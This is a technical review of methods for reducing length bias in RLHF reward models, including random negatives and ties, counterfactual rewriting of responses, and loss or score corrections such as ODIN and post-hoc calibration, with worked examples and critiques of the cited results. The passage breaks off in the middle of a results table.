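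To test the two models, they sampled 8 or 64 responses to each AlpacaEval 2 prompt and added the phrase to each response with a probability of 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. Each model then selected the best response. A model that ignores the phrase should select it about as often as it occurs. A model that always prefers the phrase will select it whenever at least one response has it, which happens with probability

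1 − (1 − p)^N

where p is the probability of adding the phrase and N is the number of responses. At p = 5%, this is 34% with 8 responses and 96% with 64. Best-of-N selection can thus turn a rare cue into a very common one.

The model trained with random negatives and ties was less likely than the ordinary model to select the phrase. The same was true in a second test, in which 10% of the chosen responses were set in bold and an emoji was then added to 10% of them.

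These results support the method because the added pairs don't remove the planted cue from the original ones. Whenever the phrase appears in an original pair, the response that has it wins. In the added pairs, the phrase is about as common among losing responses as winning ones before filtering, and it also appears in ties. The model must have applied some of what it learned from off-topic pairs when choosing between on-topic responses.

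Length is probably harder to unlearn than a planted phrase. Only a tenth of the chosen responses contain the phrase, and a model can ignore it without losing accuracy on ordinary pairs, whereas length is often a fair sign of quality.

The test also doesn't show how often the cue leads a model to select a worse response. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. It adds a prefix to chosen and rejected responses in a labelled test set, each with a probability of 0.3, then measures preference accuracy. If the additions are independent, 42% of pairs will have the prefix on only one response, and in half of those it will be on the rejected one. The same design would work for length, with filler text in place of the prefix.

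### The causal argument for random negatives

*RRM* also offers a theoretical reason to expect less dependence on length. Its causal graph contains the prompt, the two responses, a contextual signal S, an artifact A and the preference label. S is how much better one response meets the needs of the prompt, so it depends on the prompt and both responses. A depends only on the responses. It can stand for length, formatting, stock phrases or several such features at once, and they don't have to be named in advance. This is an advantage over methods such as ODIN, which correct only for length.

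The contextual signal affects the label. The open question is whether the artifact also has a direct effect on it. *RRM* writes the preference roughly as

log-odds that the first response wins = βs × S + βa × A + a constant

If βa is zero, the artifact has no direct effect.

The paper's first proposition, that ordinary preference data can't always show whether βa is zero, is correct. The proof uses an extreme case in which the artifact and the contextual signal are perfectly correlated, as in the earlier example with a point per fact and a point per twenty words.

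However, it covers only one source of length bias. If raters themselves favour longer responses, βa is above zero in the labels, and a model that fits the labels perfectly will learn the bias. More data would not help then, even if the model could distinguish the two effects.

According to the second proposition, training on the original and added pairs together removes the direct effect of the artifact. The argument relies on two conditions that should hold if no such effect exists:

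- Once both responses are fixed, the artifact gives no further information about the label. The added pairs represent this by keeping two responses and changing the prompt.
- Once the contextual signal is fixed, the artifact gives no further information about the label. The added pairs represent this by keeping an on-topic winner and changing the off-topic loser.

The proof is by contradiction. A direct effect of the artifact would violate these conditions, but the labels of the added pairs satisfy them, so the artifact can't have a direct effect.

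The condition about fixed responses is too weak to rule anything out for length. Fixing two responses also fixes their lengths, so length can't add information about the label, whether or not raters prefer longer responses.

A larger gap in the proof is that the added pairs are labelled by rule, while the original pairs keep their original labels. If raters favoured length when they compared two on-topic responses, that preference is still in the training set. A model can satisfy every added pair and keep its whole length bias. For example, suppose every response is either long or short, and the longer one wins 60% of the original pairs. A reward model could give 0 to every off-topic response, 10 to short on-topic responses and 10.41 to long on-topic ones.

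| Kind of pair | Margin | Loss | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, both on topic | 0.41 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| On-topic against random negative | At least 10 | Below 0.0001 | Close to 0 |
| Tie between off-topic responses | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

An unbiased model that scored every on-topic response 10 would do equally well on the added pairs, but its loss on the original pairs would be 0.693, so training would favour the biased model. The proposition fails here because the example combines relevance and length in a way that the added pairs do not cover.

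A real model may not limit its length bonus to on-topic responses, as the biased model in the example does. If it applied the same bonus to every response, the ties would penalize that bonus. With as many ties between long and short responses as there are original pairs, the best bonus would fall from 0.41 to 0.20. There is reason to expect some of the bonus to be shared between on-topic and off-topic responses. Shinoda and colleagues found length-related neurons mostly in early layers, where a network has processed little of the meaning, and the planted-prefix test suggests that what a model learns from off-topic pairs carries over. The length bias will most likely weaken but not disappear.

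Singhal and colleagues' results are consistent with this, although random pairing has no ties and so does even less to discourage a shared length bonus. Their models kept length correlations of 0.35 to 0.43, as one would expect if they had learned relevance from the added pairs but still used length to choose between on-topic answers.

Testing a model on rewritten responses would help show how much of the remaining correlation is bias. Lu and colleagues compared lengthened and shortened versions of the same answers, but they tested only an ordinary model and their own method. A developer who uses random negatives can run the same test, but should use pairs of on-topic responses, because off-topic pairs can make a biased model look better than it is.

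The length bias remains in the original pairs, so another option is to balance them by length before adding the random negatives. Balancing affects how the reward model ranks on-topic responses, while the added pairs teach relevance and might make up for some of the lost accuracy. Singhal and colleagues tested the two changes separately, so it is unclear whether the changes work well together.

### Choosing harder negatives

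A reward model soon stops learning from a comparison in which the negative is obviously wrong, such as an egg recipe given in answer to a question about the sky. Negatives that are harder to reject would stay useful for longer. The filter in *RRM* finds some of these by keeping the pairs that the first model gets wrong, but a developer can also choose hard negatives more deliberately.

One way to get a harder negative is to draw it from a similar prompt. *RRM* describes earlier work by Shen and colleagues (2023), who swapped instructions or responses for similar ones and found that reward models were often inconsistent. A response about read-only memory is a harder negative for the RAM question than a recipe. But a response to a similar prompt may also answer the original one. For example, a full explanation of how to boil eggs could be a good answer to the question of how long to boil them,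 and the pair would then have the wrong label.

Another way is to match surface features, which *RRM* lists as future work. When responses come from several datasets, a reward model may learn to detect whether a prompt and response come from the same dataset, rather than whether the response answers the question. Shuffling within each dataset would remove this clue. A developer can also choose negatives by length. If the off-topic and on-topic responses are about equally long, the pair teaches relevance without teaching anything about length. Choosing longer negatives can partly offset the original length imbalance. On RLCD, even if the longer response were rejected in every added pair, a 25% addition would only bring length-rule agreement down to 50.5%.

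Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, avoids easy negatives by keeping the losing response on topic. They have a language model make a good answer worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and they label the original as the winner. Both answers are relevant, so the reward model has to compare their content. Crome also adds improved answers and tied pairs, so its results can't be attributed to the degraded answers alone.

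Crome's average RewardBench accuracy was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than that of training with random negatives and ties, for all three starting models in both pairwise and Bradley-Terry form. Its advantage was largest on Safety, at 6.5 to 12.4 points. But it did worse on Chat Hard in three of the six comparisons, so models seem to learn something about following the prompt from random negatives that they don't fully learn from degraded answers.

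The degraded answers may also reintroduce a length bias. A language model can make an answer less complete by deleting facts, which leaves the preferred original longer than the degraded version. If that happens often, the new pairs will reward length as well as completeness, and their length-rule agreement will be well above 50%.

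## Rewriting responses so that length and content vary separately

Random negatives train a reward model to recognize whether a response fits its prompt, but most of a policy's responses do, so the model still has to rank on-topic answers. Counterfactual rewriting adds pairs of on-topic answers to the training data by having a language model change either the length or the content of a response while keeping the other fixed. This can separate length from quality more directly than random negatives can, if the edits change nothing else and the new pairs are labeled correctly.

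### Three versions of one answer

Suppose a prompt asks why ice floats on water, and a response explains it correctly in 16 words. An editing model then writes a padded version and a version of the same length with an error:

| Version | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ice floats because water expands as it freezes, which makes ice less dense than liquid water. | 16 |
| Padded | There is a simple reason why ice floats on water. Ice floats because water expands as it freezes, and this expansion is what makes ice less dense than liquid water. In other words, frozen water is less dense than water in its liquid form, which is why it floats. | 49 |
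| Same length, with an error | Ice floats because water contracts as it freezes, which makes ice less dense than liquid water. | 16 |

The scores for these three versions distinguish the two reward models described earlier, one of which gives a point per fact and the other a point per twenty words. The fact-counting model scores the padded version the same as the original and the wrong version lower. The word-counting model scores the padded version 1.65 points higher than the original and the wrong version the same.

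The two edits also affect training differently. If a model's score is a × quality + b × length, the padded version scores 33 × b higher than the original, so labelling the pair as a tie pushes b towards zero. The original scores higher than the wrong version by a × the difference in quality, whatever the value of b. Training on that pair can increase a, but it doesn't penalise an existing length bonus.

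Combining the edits gives a harder pair, in which the short correct answer is preferred to a padded version of the wrong one. To rank this pair correctly, the reward model has to give the error more weight than the extra words. A random negative can't provide any of these comparisons, because the model can score it low for being off topic without weighing accuracy against length.

### From 50,000 pairs to 412,286

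Kim and colleagues built a large training set from both kinds of edit:

1. **Select pairs.** They began with 699,000 preference pairs from seven sources and sorted the responses into five bins, with boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens. They kept pairs in which the preferred response was longer and fell into a different bin, but dropped those four bins apart. From the remaining 225,358 pairs, they sampled 50,000.
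2. **Edit the responses.** GPT-4o-mini wrote about 474,000 versions that were meant to keep the content and change the length, and 471,000 that were meant to do the reverse.
3. **Check the meaning.** A classifier removed versions that seemed to have failed, leaving about 473,000 and 466,000.
4. **Find flips.** They discarded the original preference labels and scored the pairs with OpenLLaMA-3B. They selected the 23,651 pairs with a flip ratio above 0.5, meaning that most of the changes in length reversed the model's ranking.
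5. **Relabel.** Suppose the model scored the longer response A above B, but scored B above A′, a version of A cut to B's length. They added a pair with B as chosen and A′ as rejected. They also added pairs in which A beats A″, a version of A with altered content and about the same length.
6. **Retrain.** The final 412,286 pairs trained reward models with a loss that reaches zero once the chosen response leads by 0.5 points.

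The meaning check is weaker than its near-perfect pass rate suggests. Kim and colleagues trained the classifier on the same edits that it later filtered. They labelled every edit meant to preserve content as having the same meaning and every edit meant to change content as having a different one, regardless of what GPT-4o-mini had written. The classifier therefore learned to recognise which instruction had produced a text, so the pass rate mostly shows that the two types of edit are easy to tell apart.

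The instructions also made some loss of meaning likely. They required GPT-4o-mini to make a response 40% shorter and to reach the target bin. Cutting a 300-token response by 40% leaves 180 tokens, but reaching the bin from 41 to 98 tokens requires a cut of at least 67%, which removes information unless the response was mostly padding.

Some edits meant to change a response's content don't clearly make the response worse. In Kim and colleagues' example, the original answer discusses a musician's albums. One edit changes his fourth album to his fifth and replaces other facts, which is a reason to prefer the original. Another keeps the facts and adds the names of two hit songs. A reader might well prefer that version, yet the pipeline treats altered versions as worse than the original.

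### Whether a flip shows that length decided the preference

The relabelling assumes that if A loses its lead when shortened, the model preferred A for its length. To test this, suppose A is better than B by d points of quality and longer by n tokens, and that shortening A to B's length costs q points of quality. Under the earlier formula, the two margins are

A over B = a × d + b × n

A′ over B = a × (d − q)

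A flip means that the first is positive and the second is negative. If the edit preserved quality perfectly, q is zero, so d must be negative. B then has the better content, and A scored higher only because it was longer. The relabelling is then correct, at least by how the model scores content.

A lossy edit can cause a flip without any length bias. Let a be 1, b be 0, d be 2 and q be 3. An unbiased model correctly scores A above B by 2 points and B above A′ by 1. The new label, B over A′, is still right because A′ is worse, but it doesn't follow that B is also better than A. Kim and colleagues do draw this conclusion, but their new pairs compare B with A′ and not with A, which limits the effect of this mistake.

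A more serious problem is that the flips come from OpenLLaMA-3B's preferences, not the annotators'. In all 50,000 pairs, the original label favoured the longer response. When the model also starts out preferring A and then flips, the new pair contradicts the annotators if A′ has kept A's content. Suppose the annotators pick the better content 65% of the time, the model does so 55% of the time when lengths match, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the annotators are right is

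0.65 × 0.45 / (0.65 × 0.45 + 0.35 × 0.55) = 60%

The new label would be wrong in 60% of these cases. It would be right more often than wrong only if the model judged content more reliably than the annotators. That seems unlikely, because OpenLLaMA-3B is a general language model that wasn't built to predict preferences.

Requiring most of the rewrites to reverse the ranking reduces the influence of any single bad edit. The flip ratios also clustered near 0 and 1, so for many pairs either nearly all the rewrites reversed the ranking or almost none did. But consistent flips can still be wrong if the model misjudges the content in the same way each time. Human raters could test the assumption directly by comparing A′ with B in a few hundred of the flipped pairs.

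### Accuracy at the level of guessing

Kim and colleagues tested five 3-billion-parameter models. The last column below gives accuracy on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a response at least two length bins shorter than the alternative.

| Reward model | RewardBench average | Chat | Safety | Shorter response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 48.6% | 71.8% | 33.4% | 24.9% |
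| ODIN | 49.6% | 49.9% | 51.4% | 46.3% |
| Plain language model, trained on the new pairs | 48.6% | 46.6% | 50.4% | 50.8% |
| Existing reward model, retrained through an adapter | 49.7% | 73.2% | 33.2% | 24.8% |
| Existing reward model, fully retrained | 50.6% | 49.1% | 52.9% | 49.3% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the method reduces length bias without compromising general performance, and that the fully retrained models perform more evenly across categories. Average accuracy did hold steady, but random scores would also be even, at 50% in every column. The existing model had little accuracy to lose on average, and full retraining lowered its accuracy by 22.7 points in the one category shown where it had done well.

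Its original scores look like those of a model that relies heavily on length. It did well on Chat, where better answers are often longer, and badly on Safety, where the better answer is often a short refusal. Full retraining brought both scores close to 50%, which would happen if the model had stopped using length and had little else to base its judgments on.

RewardBench 2 asks a model to pick the best of four responses, so guessing gets 25%. Full retraining lowered average accuracy by 1.7 points, from 29.3% to 27.6%. Kim and colleagues report the existing model's average as 25.0%, which would make this a gain, but its five category scores average 29.3%. Factuality improved from 36.4% to 46.1%, but maths fell from 35.0% to 24.4% and precise instruction following from 27.5% to 19.7%.

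The evidence on length is clearer. Accuracy on pairs with a shorter preferred response roughly doubled with full retraining, and plots of reward against length show a strong upward trend before retraining and a much weaker one after. But the paper gives no correlation coefficient, so how much the correlation fell can't be compared with the results for length balancing or random negatives.

When trained with an adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, the model kept both its high Chat score and its length bias. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the limits of partial retraining. The new pairs may also be responsible, because they compare responses from the same length bin and so barely penalise an existing length bonus. Full retraining, by contrast, may have erased the bonus along with much else the model had learned. Repeating the experiment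 with a current reward model, which has more accuracy to lose, would be a much better test.

### Three other ways to build the pairs

Other researchers change different parts of the comparison. Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthen the rejected response and still label it as rejected. Crome, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, improves or damages one quality of an answer at a time. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the response unchanged and adds a length instruction to the prompt.

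| Method | Held fixed during the edit | New pairs | Baselines | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Content of the rejected response | 1,000 for length | The same models before retraining | Almost unchanged on RewardBench |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Other qualities of the answer, but not its length | One per answer and quality, plus ties, then filtered | Ordinary training; random negatives and ties | Up 5.0 to 16.9 points on RewardBench over ordinary training |
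| Cai and colleagues | The whole response | Two per original pair | Ordinary training; direct training on length instructions | Reported to rise |

### Lengthening the rejected response

Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make rejected responses longer and change nothing else. Each new pair has the original chosen response as the winner and the lengthened response as the loser. They used adapters to retrain four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters on 1,000 such pairs.

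On the test pairs described earlier, which differ mainly in wordiness, retraining lowered the reward models' preference for the wordier response from 60.1% to about 45%. People preferred it in 33.7% of the pairs, so retraining closed more than half of the gap between the models and people.

The 95% confidence interval for this change runs from 0.7 to 29.7 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. This calculation assumes that the before and after results are independent, but they come from the same pairs, so a paired analysis would probably give a narrower interval. Disagreement with the human majority fell by 3.4 points, with an interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. The models picked the wordier response less often, but the data don't show that they became better at picking the response people preferred.

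The human votes were also noisy. After removing ties and fully split votes, Bharadwaj and colleagues had 89 pairs for length, with an average agreement of 71.9%, counting a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. That average implies that the three raters were unanimous on only about 16% of the pairs. Another set of raters might well have produced different majorities, so a reward model can't agree closely with these.

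Training adapters on 1,000 pairs had a visible effect here, while training an adapter on 412,286 pairs had almost none in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different models and tests, but their pairs also differed. Here, the lengthened response is always the rejected one, so a reward model can reduce its loss by rewarding length less. However, the pairs don't isolate length, because the chosen response was already better than the rejected one. The model can also fit them by judging content or by penalising every long response.

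Anyone repeating the method would also need a clearer rule for choosing which pairs to edit. Bharadwaj and colleagues edit pairs in which neither response shows the bias, but for length they count the longer response as biased. Taken literally, this rule would leave only pairs of equal length.

They also trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each. The preference for wordier responses fell to 45.2%, almost the same as with 1,000 pairs for length alone, and average RewardBench accuracy fell by about 0.9 points. A developer who wants to correct several biases may therefore not need a separate reward model for each.

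### Changing one quality at a time

Crome starts from the qualities that make an answer good and doesn't need a list of biases to remove. Srivastava and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash identify qualities such as factuality and clarity, then rewrite answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. The model improved answers that were weak in one quality and damaged answers that were strong in one. The better version of each answer became the winner, and the other became the loser.

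In the ice example, damaging factuality could produce the sentence saying that water contracts. Improving completeness could add that the molecules spread out into an open lattice as water freezes. That addition makes the answer both better and longer, so training on the new pair still rewards length.

To counter this, Srivastava and colleagues put pairs of answers under an unrelated prompt and label each pair a tie. But as with the ties in *RRM*, a reward model could fit these labels by rewarding length only in on-topic answers.

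They also tested other kinds of tie. In one, the editing model rewrites the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content but keeps the rejected answer's style. Both answers stay on topic and differ mainly in style, so this tie is closer to the padded pair in the ice example. This version did best on reWordBench, the test of meaning-preserving edits, while the version with ties under unrelated prompts did best on RewardBench. Every version with ties did better than the improved and damaged answers alone.

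For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, accuracy depended strongly on the test:

| Model type | Training | UltraFeedback | reWordBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Ordinary | 74.6% | 60.0% | 81.2% |
| Pairwise | Random negatives and ties | 75.2% | 64.7% | 82.5% |
| Pairwise | Crome | 74.0% | 72.7% | 87.8% |
| Bradley-Terry | Ordinary | 74.6% | 61.5% | 79.1% |
| Bradley-Terry | Random negatives and ties | 74.8% | 65.7% | 83.5% |
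| Bradley-Terry | Crome | 74.0% | 69.8% | 85.5% |

On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the training dataset, Crome was about half a point less accurate than ordinary training. On the other two benchmarks, it was 6 to 13 points more accurate. One would expect this if models had learned shortcuts from ordinary training that work on UltraFeedback but fail elsewhere. Crome's RewardBench averages also varied less across three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.09 points (pairwise) and 0.27 (Bradley-Terry), compared with 0.56 and 0.68 for ordinary training.

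Another possible explanation is that the reward model learned from Gemini's knowledge of what makes an answer better. Srivastava and colleagues tested this with a weaker editor, Gemma-3-27B. Crome's lead over random negatives and ties fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the benefit goes beyond the editor's knowledge. They may be right, but the choice of editor clearly matters, since the lead more than halved on both benchmarks.

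They also argue that, under simplified conditions, part of the error in estimating the true reward grows with the square root of log(k + ℓ) / m, where k is the number of real qualities, ℓ is the number of irrelevant features and m is the number of edited examples. Raising k + ℓ from 100 to 10,000 would increase this part by only 41%, so a developer would not need to list every irrelevant feature.

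However, the argument depends on being able to change a real quality without changing any irrelevant feature. This isn't possible when adding facts makes an answer longer, and Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that such changes occur. Their robustness results are encouraging, but they measure accuracy after various edits, not how much less the model depends on length.

### Adding a length instruction to the prompt

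Cai and colleagues first tested how much ordinary reward models use the prompt. They trained six models on OpenAssistant, a collection of human conversations, then replaced the prompts in the test set. One model based on Qwen2.5-7B ranked 63.0% of pairs correctly with the real prompts, 62.2% when the words "empty prompt" replaced them, and 60.6% with prompts from other conversations. All six models gave the same ranking at least 85% of the time after these changes.

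The longer response was preferred in 59.8% of the test pairs, and no model's accuracy exceeded that figure by more than about four points. Cai and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o turn each test pair into two, one where the chosen response is longer and one where the rejected response is longer. Always picking the longer response is then right 50% of the time, and no pairs have to be dropped. Most of the ordinary models scored below 60% on the new test set.

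The simplest way to teach a reward model about length instructions is to add them to the prompts and label responses by whether they comply. When Cai and colleagues tried versions of this, the models quickly learned to follow the instructions, but their accuracy on the rewritten test set rose at first and then fell, because they had started to score responses more on compliance and less on quality.

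Their own method, response-conditioned modelling, compares the same response under two prompts:

1. For a chosen response, they add a length instruction that the response violates. The response should score higher under the original prompt.
2. For a rejected response, they add a length instruction that the response satisfies. The response should score higher under the prompt with the instruction.

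For example, the 16-word explanation of ice should lose points when the prompt sets a limit of 10 words. If it were a rejected response, it should gain points when the prompt sets a limit of 20. This trains the model to consider length when the user specifies it. Cai and colleagues expect that learning to judge length explicitly will weaken the model's hidden preference for longer responses, and report improvements in both judging quality and following length instructions.

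The loss does not guarantee this effect. Both sides of each comparison contain the same response, so any fixed bonus for its length cancels out:

(quality + length bonus + compliance) − (quality + length bonus) = compliance

A model could learn to follow length instructions perfectly and still score longer responses higher when the prompt has no length instruction. Response quality also cancels out. The original preference enters only indirectly, because chosen responses always win under their original prompts and rejected responses always lose under theirs. Any reduction in length bias must therefore come from how the network generalises, and a developer would need to test for it using prompts without length instructions.

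This design has an advantage when users ask for a particular length. A model trained to ignore length altogether can't score a response on whether it meets a 200-word limit. Length balancing and random negatives don't train a model to do this either.

### Traces of the editing model

An editing model leaves traces in the text, such as certain phrases or a more polished style. If edited responses are usually the rejected ones in their preference pairs, a reward model can learn to penalize these traces without learning anything about length or quality.

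In Bharadwaj and colleagues' new pairs, the edited response always loses. In Kim and colleagues' training set, it loses in all of the roughly 214,000 pairs that compare an original response with its edited version. In the other 199,000 pairs, it loses if it was made from the response the model first preferred and wins if it was made from the other response. If these two outcomes are equally common, always rejecting the edited response would be correct for about 76% of the pairs in Kim and colleagues' training set.

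Crome includes both improved and damaged versions of responses, which makes rejecting edited text a less useful shortcut. The improved versions are preferred and the damaged ones are rejected, so the shortcut would be right only half the time if the filtered data contained equal numbers of each. A developer can also have the editing model rewrite both responses, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for their test pairs but not their training pairs.

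A developer can easily check for this problem before training by counting how often the edited response wins and training a small classifier to distinguish edited from unedited text. If the classifier does well and edited responses mostly lose, the reward model can also predict the preferred response by detecting edits.

### Penalising good long answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that their method could overcorrect. Before retraining, the reward models' preference for structured responses already matched people's. The added training pairs, in which structured responses lose, reduced this preference, and disagreement with the human majority rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. Disagreement also rose for flattering responses, from 40.6% to 44.4%. Both rises are within the margin of error, but a rise is what one would expect from correcting a bias the model doesn't have.

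The same could happen with length, especially in newer reward models. Fein and colleagues found that several of these already penalise padded answers. Training them on pairs in which the longer response always loses would probably strengthen that penalty.

The choice of label affects how large the length penalty can become. If the padded version of the ice answer is always labeled the loser, the model can keep reducing its loss by increasing the penalty. If the pair is labeled a tie, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. If people slightly prefer the shorter version, a developer can use the rate at which they choose the padded one as the target. With a target of 33.7%, the loss is lowest when the padded version scores about 0.68 points below the shorter one.

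The training data also needs pairs in which the longer answer is better. In the ice example, a developer could add a version that explains the open lattice and label it as better than the original for a prompt that asks for detail. A model that penalised all long answers would get this pair wrong. Without such pairs, a model could correctly rank every padded answer below its shorter version and still mark down a full explanation.

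### The cost of rewriting

Rewriting can require far more computation than the other changes to the data. Kim and colleagues generated about 945,000 edited comparisons from 50,000 original pairs and trained on fewer than half of them. At 200 tokens each, all the edited comparisons come to about 190 million generated tokens, not counting the instructions. Srivastava and colleagues warn that Crome, which makes several model calls per original pair, could also require a lot of computation for very large datasets.

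A much smaller set may be enough to test whether the method is worthwhile. Bharadwaj and colleagues saw an effect with 1,000 rewrites. Cai and colleagues' training pairs need no rewritten responses, because a program can count the words and choose a suitable length limit. A developer could first rewrite 1,000 responses and have people read 100 of them. If the meaning has changed in 10 of those, the error rate for the whole set is probably between about 5% and 18%, and it would be better to fix the editing instructions before generating more.

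## Changing the loss or the score instead of the data

A developer can also leave the preference pairs unchanged and correct for length in the training loss or in the scores of a trained reward model. These corrections keep every pair, and some need no retraining, but the developer has to identify length as the problem and measure it.

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model a second output to absorb the effect of length. FiMi-RM (Zhao and colleagues) learns a curve of reward against length and trains the model to stop following it. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) fits such a curve to the scores of trained models and subtracts it. Shinoda and colleagues overwrite neurons that track length and other style features. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) adjusts how much length counts according to the prompt.

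| Method | Test | Accuracy | Dependence on length | Data change among the baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | OpenAssistant, one 7B model | 70.1% → 69.2% | Correlation 0.451 → −0.03 | None |
| FiMi-RM | Dialogue pairs, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% → 69.8% | Accuracy gap 23.8 → 7.9 points | None |
| Post-hoc calibration | RewardBench, 33 models | Up 3.1 points on average | Mean absolute rank correlation 0.293 → 0.023 | None |
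| Neuron intervention | RewardBench, FsfairX | 86.7% → 86.8% | Longer response preferred in 63.2% → 63.4% of newly labelled pairs | None |
| Prompt-adaptive | WebGPT, one 7B model | 62.2% → 63.2% | Rank correlation 0.51 → −0.02 | Length balancing |

The tests differ too much to rank the methods by these figures. Only Bu and colleagues tested a data change alongside their own method. Kim and colleagues compared ODIN with training on rewritten responses, but both models scored close to chance.

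### A second output for length

An ordinary reward model ends in a linear layer that turns the network's final representation into a score. ODIN has two such layers, one for quality and one for length, and trains them with three losses:

1. The Bradley-Terry loss applies to the sum of the two outputs, so together they have to explain the labels.
2. A correlation loss pushes the quality output's correlation with length towards 0 and the length output's towards 1.
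3. An orthogonality loss pushes the weights of the two layers towards right angles, so that they read different parts of the representation.

The developer then discards the length output. Suppose a padded answer scores 0.3 points lower than a concise one on quality and 0.5 higher on length. The padded answer has the higher total, and a rater might have preferred it too, but the concise answer ranks first on quality alone.

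Chen and colleagues trained on 22,000 pairs from OpenAssistant. Without the third loss, accuracy stayed at 70.1% and the correlation was −0.05, so most of the change in correlation came from the second loss. They consider the drop in accuracy to 69.2% with the third loss insignificant because the chosen response is longer in 66% of their test pairs.

The correction removed only part of the length bias, even though the correlation was near zero. The corrected model's accuracy was 82.4% when the chosen response was longer and 45.4% when it was shorter, compared with 86.8% and 39.3% for the uncorrected model. The gap shrank from 47.5 points to 37, but the corrected model still did worse than guessing when the chosen response was shorter.

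One possible reason is that ODIN computes its correlation over a batch of responses to different prompts. A model can then cancel the overall correlation by raising or lowering all the scores for a prompt, which leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged:

| Prompt | Length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 |
| A | 200 | 2.0 |
| B | 300 | 0.5 |
| B | 400 | 1.5 |

The correlation across all four responses is zero, even though the longer response scores one point higher on both prompts. Computing the correlation within each prompt would show whether this happened with ODIN.

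### Fitting the shape of the length effect

ODIN also penalises only the straight-line part of the link between length and reward. Zhao and colleagues designed FiMi-RM to remove curved effects too:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, which picks up a length bias.
2. Train a small network that sees only the length of a response, encoded as 32 numbers, so that its output correlates as strongly as possible with the reward.
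3. Train the reward model on the Bradley-Terry loss plus the absolute correlation between its scores and the small network's output. Every eight steps, switch between training the reward model and refitting the small network.

The refitting matters because the reward model could otherwise remove the first curve and develop another.

Zhao and colleagues plotted average reward in 25-token bins, and the line was flatter for FiMi-RM than for ODIN or a fixed length penalty. FiMi-RM also computes its correlation across prompts, so it has the same loophole as ODIN, but its much smaller accuracy gap suggests that the loophole mattered less for FiMi-RM. Zhao and colleagues discuss *RRM*'s data augmentation but did not test it.

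### Subtracting a curve from finished scores

Huang and colleagues assume that a score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias in three steps:

1. Score a set of responses and record the length of each in characters.
2. At each length, fit a weighted straight line through the scores of responses of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight. Repeat the fit with less weight on outliers.
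3. Subtract the fitted value from each score.

If 1,000-character responses typically score 2.0 and 2,000-character responses typically score 2.6, a 2,000-character response has to outscore a 1,000-character one by more than 0.6 points to rank higher. Calibrating 300,000 responses took 30 seconds on a single CPU, and a few hundred responses were enough for a usable fit.

Calibration raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.1 points across 33 models, though a few lost up to about a point. A fixed penalty per character gained 2.2 points on average. The penalty also strengthens the bias of a model that already favours short responses, whereas calibration fits a curve that can slope either way.

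The accuracy gain is better evidence for the method than the fall in length correlation is. Huang and colleagues measured the correlation on the same responses they had used to fit the curve, so it had to be close to zero. But the fit didn't use the preference labels, so it didn't guarantee a rise in accuracy.

The correlation they report also pools responses to different prompts. When Lamparth and colleagues calibrated five reward models, the pooled correlation on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value, but the correlation within prompts rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and from 0.076 to 0.096 on a second set of prompts. Part of the pooled slope probably reflects differences between prompts, and subtracting that slope penalises length on prompts where the model had little length bias before calibration.

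Another correction, mechanistic reward shaping from Fein and colleagues, shows the opposite pattern. In the same tests by Lamparth and colleagues, it lowered the average within-prompt correlation to about 0.04 and 0.01. In Fein and colleagues' own tests, the pooled rank correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441 on one model and did not change significantly on three others. The within-prompt figures are the more reliable guide. A developer using calibration could subtract each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the curve.

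Calibration can also remove score differences that reflect quality. Huang and colleagues assume that true quality doesn't differ, on average, between responses of different lengths. If average quality instead rises by 0.01 points per token, and a reward model measures quality perfectly, the fitted curve will still rise by 0.01 points per token. After calibration, an answer with 100 tokens of padding will score one point lower than its concise version, although the original model scored them equally. Huang and colleagues include a constant that can reduce the subtraction, but setting it requires knowing how much of the length effect is bias.

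Calibration can overshoot. When Shinoda and colleagues applied it to FsfairX, accuracy on RM-Bench's Easy pairs, where the better answer is the more elaborate one, fell from 88.4% to 59.6%, while accuracy on the Hard pairs rose from 49.8% to 80.1%. The model had switched from favoring elaborate answers to favoring plain ones, and its overall score stayed at 71.3%. On GRM, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, calibration brought the two scores close together, at 69.5% and 67.0%.

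### Overwriting neurons that track length

Shinoda and colleagues adjusted the activity of selected neurons in the reward model as it scored a response. Using 500 examples from RewardBench, they measured how strongly each neuron's activity correlated with five features: length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They selected the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations and replaced each one's activity with its median value. They chose the number of neurons by searching on the same 500 examples, and settled on 1.7% of those in GRM and 0.085% of those in FsfairX.

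The last column below covers pairs that each model labelled by picking the best and worst of five responses.

| Model | Correction | Accuracy, chosen longer | Accuracy, chosen shorter | Overall | Longer response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 95.1% | 77.9% | 86.7% | 63.2% |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 89.7% | 41.1% |
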